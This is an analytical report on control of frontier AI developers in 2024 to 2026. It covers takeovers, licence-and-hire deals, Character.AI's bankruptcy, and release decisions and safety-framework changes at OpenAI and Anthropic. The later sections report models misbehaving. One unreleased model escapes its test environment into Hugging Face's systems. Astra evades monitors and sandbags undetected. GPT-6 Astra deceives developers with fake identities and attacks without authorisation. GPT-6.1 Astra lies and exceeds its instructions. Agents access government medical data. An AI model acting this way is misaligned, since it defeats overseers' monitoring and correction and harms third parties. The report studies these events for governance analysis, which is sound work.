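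In September 2026, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public that year. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports him saying that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment, and on how the industry and governments could work together. He may well have been sincere, but OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait, since its losses were widening and Anthropic had overtaken it in revenue.

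A listing would not by itself give anyone else the power to choose OpenAI's directors, so it would probably not trigger the 21-day notice for a change of control. The Foundation would keep its Class N shares, but its 26% stake would shrink as the company sold new shares, making it somewhat easier for the other shareholders to remove a director. If the stake fell to 20%, for example, they would need 83% of the votes not held by the Foundation, compared with 90% when the stake was 26%.

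Going public would also lower the stake shareholders need to sue over how directors balance profit and purpose, from about $17 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation to $2 million. Investors who thought the board had held back a profitable model for too long would still have a weak case, because the charter forbids directors from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions.

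## Takeovers, hiring deals and bankruptcy, 2024 to 2026

The OpenAI Foundation would still choose OpenAI's directors after a stock market listing, but a developer's models and staff can come under new control in other ways. Between 2024 and 2026, Elon Musk's xAI became part of a rocket company, OpenAI's nonprofit received a $97.4 billion offer for its assets, larger companies hired the leaders of three AI firms, and the chatbot company Character.AI went bankrupt.

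Whether a developer's safety promises survive depends mostly on the type of deal. A buyer of all a company's shares gets the company along with its charter and contracts, and after a merger the surviving company takes on the contracts of both. In both cases, the promises last until the new owner changes them, which is often easy, as with Google's promises to DeepMind. A buyer of only assets, such as model weights, normally takes on only the obligations it agrees to accept, and a company that only hires the staff takes on none.

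### xAI, X and SpaceX

Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, similar to a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its purpose was a "material positive impact on society and the environment", according to The Decoder, and Nevada law required it to report publicly on its progress every year. The purpose was too vague to determine whether xAI should release any particular model, so the yearly report was probably more useful to outsiders than the purpose itself.

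xAI gave up this status in May 2024. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, relaying a report by CNBC, cites filings with Nevada's secretary of state. A year after the change, Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the public benefit corporations. xAI had dropped its public commitment without any change of owner, and few people had noticed.

xAI bought the social network X on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026. The Next Web (2026) reported that SpaceX paid in shares and that the deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. Musk controlled all three companies, so neither deal changed who was in charge.

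SpaceX sold shares to the public in June 2026. Its Class A shares carry one vote each, while its Class B shares carry ten and elect a majority of the directors. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after the listing at 82.3% if the banks running the sale used their full option to buy extra shares. SpaceX later announced that the banks had done so.

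Only SpaceX's Class B shareholders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. He controls those votes, so he can lose these jobs only by voting against himself, as fund overseers complained in a letter that Fortune (2026) described. The super-voting shares keep out hostile bidders, as they do at Alphabet, but at SpaceX they also let one person decide whether xAI keeps its safety promises.

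xAI could soon change owners again. On 3 December 2026, Tesla's chair said that Tesla and SpaceX were still working through questions about a possible combination. It would need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

### The offer for OpenAI

On 10 February 2025 investors led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for all the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit, which was then planning to give up control of the business. Two days later Musk said he would withdraw the offer if OpenAI abandoned that plan. The board unanimously rejected the bid on 14 February. In its letter, the board questioned whether the bid was genuine, since it was "subject to numerous conditions", and said it was not in the mission's best interests, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Rejects Elon Musk's $97.4 Billion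 Bid to Buy the Company*.

OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, so Musk could not get around the board by buying shares or electing new directors. In an ordinary Delaware company, directors who have decided to sell for cash must generally get the best price they can for shareholders. OpenAI's nonprofit board had different duties (Fortune, 2025) and did not have to accept the highest price.

The directors' duty to the mission also made Musk's bid awkward to refuse. They had to pursue the mission as well as they could, so they had to consider whether his money would serve it better than OpenAI's own plan. Rose Chan Loui, who runs a centre for nonprofit law at UCLA, discussed this problem in 80,000 Hours' *Emergency pod*. Altman had reportedly suggested paying the nonprofit about half of the $97.4 billion that Musk offered. After turning down a rival's bid, the directors would have struggled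 to justify accepting so much less from their own company.

The bid may have helped raise the value of the stake the nonprofit eventually received, though the two attorneys general were also pressing for better terms.

If the nonprofit had accepted the bid from Musk's group, it would have had to use the $97.4 billion for its charitable purpose, but the assets it sold probably would no longer have been tied to that purpose. Only the sale contract or conditions from the attorneys general could have bound the group to the mission. According to Fortune (2025), the group would not have controlled the nonprofit's board unless the sale document provided for it. The nonprofit could have continued as one of the world's richest charities, with no say over OpenAI's models.

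### Hiring the staff instead of buying the company

In a licence-and-hire deal, a larger company takes a developer's key staff and a licence to its technology without buying the developer itself. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection, which had built a chatbot called Pi, in March 2024. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) lists the parts of the deal in CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024):

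- Microsoft hired almost all of Inflection's team, including two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman (also a co-founder of DeepMind) and Karén Simonyan.
- It paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
- It increased Inflection's line of credit.
- It lent some of the former staff back to Inflection for technical support during a transition period.

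The CMA removed the sums from its published decision, but MSPoweruser's *UK's CMA greenlights Microsoft's hire of Inflection top AI minds* puts the deal at $650 million. Microsoft told the CMA that it had not wanted to buy Inflection outright because it already had its own chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi's users or brand.

Later in 2024 Google hired Character.AI's founders and licensed its technology. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) puts the deal at $2.7 billion. In June 2025 Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's AI work. The stake carried no votes, so it did not let Meta choose Scale's directors.

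These deals free the acquiring company from the developer's safety promises more completely than a purchase does. Suppose Inflection's charter had banned the release of any model with serious hacking ability and required independent trustees to choose its directors. Both rules would still have applied to Inflection after its deal with Microsoft, but it would have had few people left to build such a model. Microsoft would have had the team and the technology without having promised anything. Microsoft's offer of jobs to all of OpenAI's staff in November 2023 would have had much the same effect if they had accepted.

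A charter can give trustees a veto over licences as well as sales. OpenAI needs its Foundation's approval to sell material assets, but a non-exclusive licence might not count as a sale. Stopping staff from leaving is much harder, because California, where many AI developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Earlier that year, it had settled several lawsuits accusing it of pushing teenagers to self-harm and suicide, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Its models were a danger mainly to its own users, but the case is a useful precedent for a developer of more dangerous models because it shows how a court sells an AI company in pieces.

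Disney made the opening bid for some of the technology. For the app and its user data, Character.AI chose an opening bid of $10 million from Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated the day before. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. A court can therefore find out who is buying a developer, whereas Delaware company law does not require that disclosure in an ordinary sale of shares.

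Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December with a bid of more than $32 million. Of this, $24.7 million was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The buyer was to get the brand, the website, the apps, the AI models, and adult users' accounts and chat histories, according to the company's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney was to pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. The two bids totalled about 2% of what Google had paid for its licence two years earlier. The judge was due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December.

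In *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), Character.AI told creditors that it wanted to sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances". In such a sale, people with claims on the assets usually get a claim on the proceeds instead, so the buyer takes the assets without those claims. A developer's published safety policy has even less protection than a debt, because nobody has a claim under it. The buyer still has to obey the law, and Character.AI announced that Smirks and Pangs was committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards, but the announcement gave users no obvious way to enforce that commitment.

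Under American bankruptcy law, a company whose privacy policy forbids it to pass on personal data can sell that data only with court approval. Before approving the sale, the court must have an independent ombudsman appointed to examine the effect on consumers. Bankruptcy law has no similar procedure for a promise to test models or withhold dangerous ones.

State attorneys general can also object. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Character.AI's 48-page draft contract left out all nine conditions set by 39 states and the District of Columbia. Later in November, 42 attorneys general moved to block the sale. They said Character.AI held the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors. The final terms excluded all accounts of users under 18 and their data. The attorneys general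 had at least made those accounts a serious obstacle to the sale, but Character.AI did not say this was why it excluded them.

A developer of more dangerous models would be harder to sell safely. Suppose its most valuable asset is a model that is very good at hacking. One bidder offers $40 million and plans to publish the weights, while another offers $30 million and would keep them secure. A bankrupt company's managers have a duty to get as much as they can for its creditors. Rules like Character.AI's, which allowed "higher or otherwise better offers", would leave some room to choose the safer bidder. But somebody would have to persuade the judge that safety made an offer better, and the creditors would get $10 million less.

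### What official reviews test

Outside bankruptcy, a sale may need approval from competition authorities or from officials who screen foreign investment. Neither group has a general mandate to ask whether a developer's safeguards will remain in place after the sale.

| Review | Deals it covers | What officials test |
|---|---|---|
| Competition review in the UK and the US | Deals that combine businesses, often above a certain size | Whether the deal could substantially reduce competition |
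| US foreign investment screening | Foreign purchases of US businesses, and some smaller stakes in sensitive ones | Risk to US national security |
| China's security review | Foreign investment in sensitive Chinese businesses | Risk to China's national security |

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal seven weeks later. It found that hiring a team with the right know-how might count as a merger, even without other assets, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless skilled people keep developing it. The CMA treated this deal as a merger because Microsoft had taken both the team and a licence, which let the team continue Inflection's work under a new owner.

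The CMA then concluded that the deal would not reduce competition in chatbots or in the large models behind them, because Pi had few users and rivals could easily copy its features. A small developer with reckless plans would pass this test as easily as one with excellent safeguards.

In the same decision, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's business because it found that Microsoft's 2019 investment had allowed it to materially influence OpenAI's policy, even though Microsoft had no power to choose OpenAI's directors. This did not lead to a review of the partnership itself. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* concluded in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify as a merger. The CMA also found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic's commercial policy. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA gave particular weight to the fact that Google's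 agreements to supply computing power and distribute Anthropic's models were not exclusive.

American authorities also review mergers for their effect on competition. Companies must notify them before large purchases of shares or assets, but usually not before hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence. A deal of the second kind can therefore be completed before anyone reviews it.

Foreign investment screening addresses the dangers of a powerful model more directly. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can clear a deal, attach conditions to it or recommend that the president block it. A 2018 law let it review some investments that do not give the buyer control, including stakes in businesses with critical technology (Zhou 2026, *The Meta-Manus deal*). For example, CFIUS could require a foreign buyer to keep model weights in the United States. That would make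 it harder for a foreign government to steal them, but the new owner could still release the model to the public. CFIUS cannot review one American company's purchase of another, so a domestic buyer could scrap a developer's safety policy without facing this kind of review.

### China makes Meta give up Manus

China went further than reviewing a sale beforehand and banned one months after it was announced. In December 2025 Meta said it was buying Manus, an AI agent company based in Singapore but started in China, for more than $2 billion. Chinese officials began looking into the deal in January, and on 27 April 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top planning agency, banned it and told the parties to withdraw. By then the Manus website already described the company as part of Meta, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

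The order was a single sentence and gave no reasons. The law firm O'Melveny notes that it named the Manus "project" rather than a particular company, which suggests that officials cared little about where Manus was legally based. Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks officials were probably worried about losing AI technology, data and skilled people to an American competitor, and saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. Neither the order nor his explanation mentions whether Manus's agents would be less safe under Meta.

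Meta replied that the deal had "complied fully with applicable law", but Meta still lost Manus. In June, Manus's early investors, including Tencent, planned to buy it back for $2 billion, according to The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reported that by early September Manus had backed up and restored its data and was again operating independently under its founders.

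A government can therefore reverse the purchase of an AI company months after the buyer has taken over. But the buyer's engineers would keep what they had learned, and a reversal would come too late if the buyer had already published a dangerous model.

China's rules could also cover deals in which no one buys a company's shares. Zhou explains that the rules define control to include the ability to materially influence a business's decisions, staff, finances or technology. Under that definition, officials might be able to stop a foreign company from hiring a Chinese developer's team and licensing its technology.

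### When a new owner would be safer

A sale can also make a developer safer. A company that is running out of money may cut safety testing or fail to protect its weights from theft, and a richer owner could pay for both testing and security. A merger between two competitors could give them less reason to rush. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its Charter when it promised to help a safer rival, and in 2023 its directors considered letting Anthropic take over its leadership. A rule that blocked every sale would also protect careless founders from takeovers.

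It is hard to tell in advance which buyers will be careful. Musk said he wanted to turn OpenAI into an "open-source, safety-focused force", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board rejects Musk's takeover attempt*. Altman thought Musk wanted to neutralise a competitor. Musk may have been sincere, but xAI had given up its benefit corporation status nine months before the bid. Open-sourcing could also conflict with safety, because publishing a model's weights is irreversible.

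A seller or a court can settle the most important matters before a sale closes, so that they don't depend on the buyer's intentions. The terms of Character.AI's sale keep children's chats from the buyer, so it doesn't have to promise to handle them carefully. Similarly, the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities could be deleted or transferred to a secure government laboratory before the new owner takes over. The buyer would pay less, and it could still train a similar model later if it also hired the staff.

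## Who decided on releases in 2026

In most release decisions, staff test a model, managers look at the results and somebody approves the launch, without any change in who owns the developer. The developer's safety framework sets out who does each job. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had to decide what to do with models that were unusually good at hacking.

### The final word at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the final decision on a release to the chief executive or his designee, who does not need prior approval from the Safety and Security Committee.

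OpenAI staff first test a model for three kinds of dangerous capability: help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. They send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The group judges whether the model has reached the High or Critical threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive then decides, and he may accept any remaining risk.

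The group can't block a release by withholding its recommendation, because the chief executive may decide without it. He or his designee also appoints the group's chair, who makes its final decisions when needed, and its members, who serve one-year terms. A member who kept recommending delays could lose the seat within a year. But any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for very sensitive information, so a chief executive who ignored a warning would struggle to hide it from his staff.

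Under the framework, the Safety and Security Committee has "visibility" into the process. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision "where necessary". The procedure sets no waiting period between the chief executive's approval and the launch, so the directors may have to act quickly.

OpenAI's later agreement with California gave the committee the power to halt a release. The contract behind that power is secret and may require management to wait for the committee's approval. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to meet its legal obligations, still refers readers to the 2025 procedure. Most likely, the chief executive decides, and the release goes ahead unless the committee halts it.

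### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the chief executive and a safety officer decided on releases together. Anthropic replaced that policy with a substantially new version on 24 February 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published Risk Reports and for outside experts to review them.

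An amendment of 29 April 2026 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust a larger role in these reviews. According to Anthropic, the trustees can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers, and the company must brief them regularly. The amendment helps the trustees discover a danger but does not let them stop a release themselves.

It is less clear whether a release has to go to Anthropic's board. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen "any explicit mandate" for this. The board could still take over the decision, but only if the directors knew about it.

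Google DeepMind's framework, as it stood in early 2025, left approval to internal bodies, such as the company's AGI Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council, rather than to one person. No nonprofit or trust has authority over these councils.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | Staff | Staff, with outside review of some reports | Staff |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | A safety officer, who also shared the decision (2025 policy) | Not a separate role |
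| Who decides? | Chief executive or his designee | Chief executive and safety officer (2025 policy) | Internal councils |
| Who receives information? | Safety and Security Committee | Board and trustees | Google's management |
| Who can overrule? | The committee and the board | The board | Google's management and Alphabet's board |

### How the frameworks scored

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates developers' risk management, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and supported each score with quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

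The median score for governance was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 75%, so competitors had already written most of the missing rules. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive in charge of risk, three companies scored 25%, and the other eight, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, scored zero. Seven of the twelve also scored zero on internal audit. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%.

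The researchers found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto at most companies. OpenAI's framework is clearer because it names the chief executive. The researchers also criticised companies for measuring their risk against competitors', because everyone's standards could then fall together. OpenAI's framework allows such comparisons. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of harmful hacking requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model that blocks only 50%. OpenAI could lower its own figure to 60% and still be more protective than the rival. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly and judge that overall risk had not meaningfully increased. It might well reach that judgement if attackers could already use the rival's model.

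These scores measure what companies have written, and the researchers acknowledge that practice may differ. A company could score well by describing a risk officer whose advice is ignored, or score badly for vague rules and still hold back a dangerous model. Anthropic's and OpenAI's decisions in 2026 are better evidence of how the companies behave, although outsiders have seen only part of how those decisions were made.

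### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic's trustees encouraged the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. If so, the trust influenced a release even though it had no formal power to stop one. The trustees' opinion would have carried weight because directors they had appointed made up a majority of the board by that month. But management may already have been planning to restrict the model, and the trustees' encouragement is not evidence that the board voted on the release.

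Safety seems the best explanation for the April decision, since Anthropic gave up the chance to sell its strongest model to everyone. But the commercial cost was smaller than if it had shelved the model, because it could still build relationships with the organisations it selected. Having a model too dangerous for public release is also good advertising for its developer. Employees who joined Anthropic for its safety mission may have wanted the restriction, but they had little reason to revolt against a chief executive who was already holding the model back.

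On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Its launch announcement described safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The release fits the safety explanation, because Anthropic added protection before widening access, but it fits a commercial one equally well, because the earlier restriction had delayed general sales by only about two months. Any role the board played in this release can only be inferred. Three days later, the US government forced Anthropic to temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models. Officials clearly wanted more caution than Anthropic had shown in June, but that is not evidence that they were responsible for its restraint in April.

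### OpenAI pauses some of its training

In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model left its test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped the research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work before letting that work resume.

A second warning concerned Astra, another unreleased model, which was not involved in the intrusion. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help.

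Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned training run was still on hold. The two-week pause was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

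OpenAI's safety framework committed it to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical threshold, until it had specified safeguards and security standards for that level. OpenAI instead let some of Astra's training and testing continue under its tightest security and delayed much of the rest. This may have complied if OpenAI had already specified the standards internally, but OpenAI itself judged whether it had. In 2025 the company had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but in August 2026, with Astra already close to the threshold or past it, OpenAI was still planning the update.

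OpenAI's account of the pause describes the work of its safety, security and research teams but does not mention the board or the Safety and Security Committee. Altman defended the decision himself, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The public evidence therefore suggests that management decided. The committee was entitled to information about such a decision and may have pressed for the pause in private, but that is only an inference from its powers.

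The events that prompted the pause are clearer than OpenAI's main motive for it. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But in its account it lists the intrusion first among the developments that made the work urgent, and some of the restrictions began immediately afterwards. The intrusion showed that OpenAI's test environments could fail, and Astra's results suggested that the next failure might do more harm.

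OpenAI said the pause brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. But a second intrusion could have cost OpenAI much more in lawsuits and lost customers, especially since it had filed to list its shares two months earlier. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources towards safety, which it would have had less reason to do if it were interested only in appearances.

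*OpenAI tightens controls*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a bill the Democratic congressman was promoting, which would require developers to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models. The White House was also developing a framework for new models, and the European Union had just gained powers to inspect them and restrict their sale. A company that could point to its own pause had a better argument against stricter rules. The timing is suggestive, but none of this shows that an official asked OpenAI to pause.

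Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models in the same week, arguing on 14 August that it would not need to pause work on its most capable ones if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies could have been right, because their models and safeguards differed, but each applied its own rules to its own tests and neither needed anyone else to agree.

### Releasing a model at the Critical level

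On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, less than four weeks after its first warning. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company limited access to the strongest hacking functions and acknowledged that this would hamper some legitimate defensive work.

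Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive may approve the release of a model rated Critical if he thinks the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework sets no numerical limit on the probability of such harm, so two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether to release the model.

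The results for Astra left room for disagreement. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, monitors flagged it for serious misbehaviour about half as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra was harder to monitor. OpenAI watches for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to underperform in tests, it could do so undetected. OpenAI stressed that these findings came mostly from tests in which it had instructed the model to evade the monitors.

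Later evidence was less reassuring. On 28 September the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. For example, it had created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, which makes the results harder to interpret, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

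Astra was the first Critical model OpenAI released, so its release was an obvious occasion for the Safety and Security Committee to get involved. The safety overview does not mention the committee. The committee may have reviewed the release thoroughly and agreed with it, or it may have received a briefing and raised no objection. Outsiders can't tell which happened, although the answer greatly affects how much protection the committee provides.

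### GPT-6.1 Astra

Within the month, OpenAI decided against another release. It had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would hold the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

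Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It was more likely than earlier models to deceive and to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task.

Such behaviour can rule out a release under OpenAI's framework even if the model is no better at hacking than its predecessor. OpenAI can argue that a capable model is safe by showing that it follows instructions and has given very few signs of deception. Without that evidence, OpenAI has to rely more on monitoring the model and restricting what it can reach. But OpenAI had just found that Astra models could sometimes evade its monitors, so it had reason not to depend on them.

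As with the August pause, the public explanation came from management. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Christiano joined the committee that month, but Jain's explanation does not connect him or the other directors to the decision. If management chose caution on its own, the committee had nothing to overrule, so the episode does not show what the committee would do if the chief executive wanted to release a model that his safety staff had failed.

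OpenAI had clear commercial reasons to go ahead with the release. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic over the delay. Some critics suspected the delay was a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubts this because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

But the decision was also easier than it looks. OpenAI already had new products to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier and two more GPT-6 models the week before. Much of what made the model unsafe also made it a worse product, because customers don't want an AI agent that lies to them and opens applications without permission. A model that obeys its users perfectly and is extremely good at hacking would be a harder test, because many customers would pay for it and most of the harm would fall on other people.

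Outside pressure may have contributed to the decision. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes it as part of a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up. The AI Security Institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on the day OpenAI confirmed the delay, but all the reasons OpenAI gave came from its own tests. Any pressure from staff is just as hard to trace. Jain's team had clearly found serious problems, and employees could ask to see a summary of the results, so releasing the model anyway would have risked an internal dispute.

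OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the failings. By mid-November it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked above Google's newest model. Holding back GPT-6.1 therefore delayed OpenAI by weeks. The delay was worthwhile if OpenAI used it to correct the deception, but much less so if it only taught the next model to pass the tests.

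Jackson approves of the decision but objects to OpenAI being the one to make it. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and after its agents accessed Australian government medical data, it apparently took weeks to tell officials. Companies that are behind, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, also have strong incentives to release a model that a more careful competitor would hold back. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

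A government reviewer would have no sales to lose, but like OpenAI's directors, it would depend on the developer for access and much of the evidence. It would also need to work fast. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first public warning about the model. A three-month review would have either delayed the release until November or finished after millions of people were already using the model.

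## Changed promises and departing safety staff, 2025 and 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made their release decisions under rules they had written and could change. On 24 February, without any takeover or replacement of its board, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mostly of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, or pause if those were not ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) contains the new wording and summarizes the earlier versions.

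| | Before February 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When must Anthropic pause? | It must "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it can't keep up with the necessary safety procedures | It must delay only if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
| What does it promise about safeguards? | "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" | It will follow its own plans, but of the stricter standards it recommends to the industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
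| How firm are its plans for new safeguards? | Requirements for the next level, with later levels largely undefined | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |

The two remaining duties to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Suppose Anthropic builds one and can't make a strong argument that the risk of a catastrophe is contained. If its nearest competitor is clearly far behind, Anthropic must delay. If two competitors are close to building similar models and both can make that argument, Anthropic must also delay until its safeguards are as good as theirs. But if one of the two can't, neither duty applies and Anthropic may continue.

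If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing out that other developers' models pose similar risks anyway, both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report that makes this case. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over Anthropic's models. In other cases, the chief executive and the safety officer approve the report and tell the board and the trustees afterwards. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to six months, not with each release, so the trustees' approval might not come before a particular launch.

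### Who could change it, and why Anthropic did

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the trust, whose trustees have no vote. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect. It announced Version 3.0 on that day, so outsiders had no time to object beforehand. They could compare the versions afterwards using a public list of changes.

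Anthropic has also begun to revise the policy more often. It published four versions between September 2023 and the end of 2025. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) took effect on 2 April, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) followed on 8 July. Some of these revisions added checks, such as giving the trustees a larger role in outside reviews.

In its announcement, Anthropic said that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic also complained that the government had put competitiveness ahead of safety, and said that one company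 might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, the policy research institute, which judged the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

Anthropic mainly argued that if a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

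Some people had relied on the old promise. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic wrote that he had asked Anthropic employees about an earlier, vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. He said they told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company and was the explicit commitment he should hold it to. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

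### OpenAI's exception for reckless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework also takes competitors into account. It requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards until a rival releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, whereas Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it is well ahead or its competitors are careful.

OpenAI's version is stricter as written, because OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after a rival has done something reckless. But the chief executive makes the final decision on whether safeguards are adequate, so he could presumably approve weaker ones himself, and OpenAI might not have to tell the public in advance.

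### The wording of the mission

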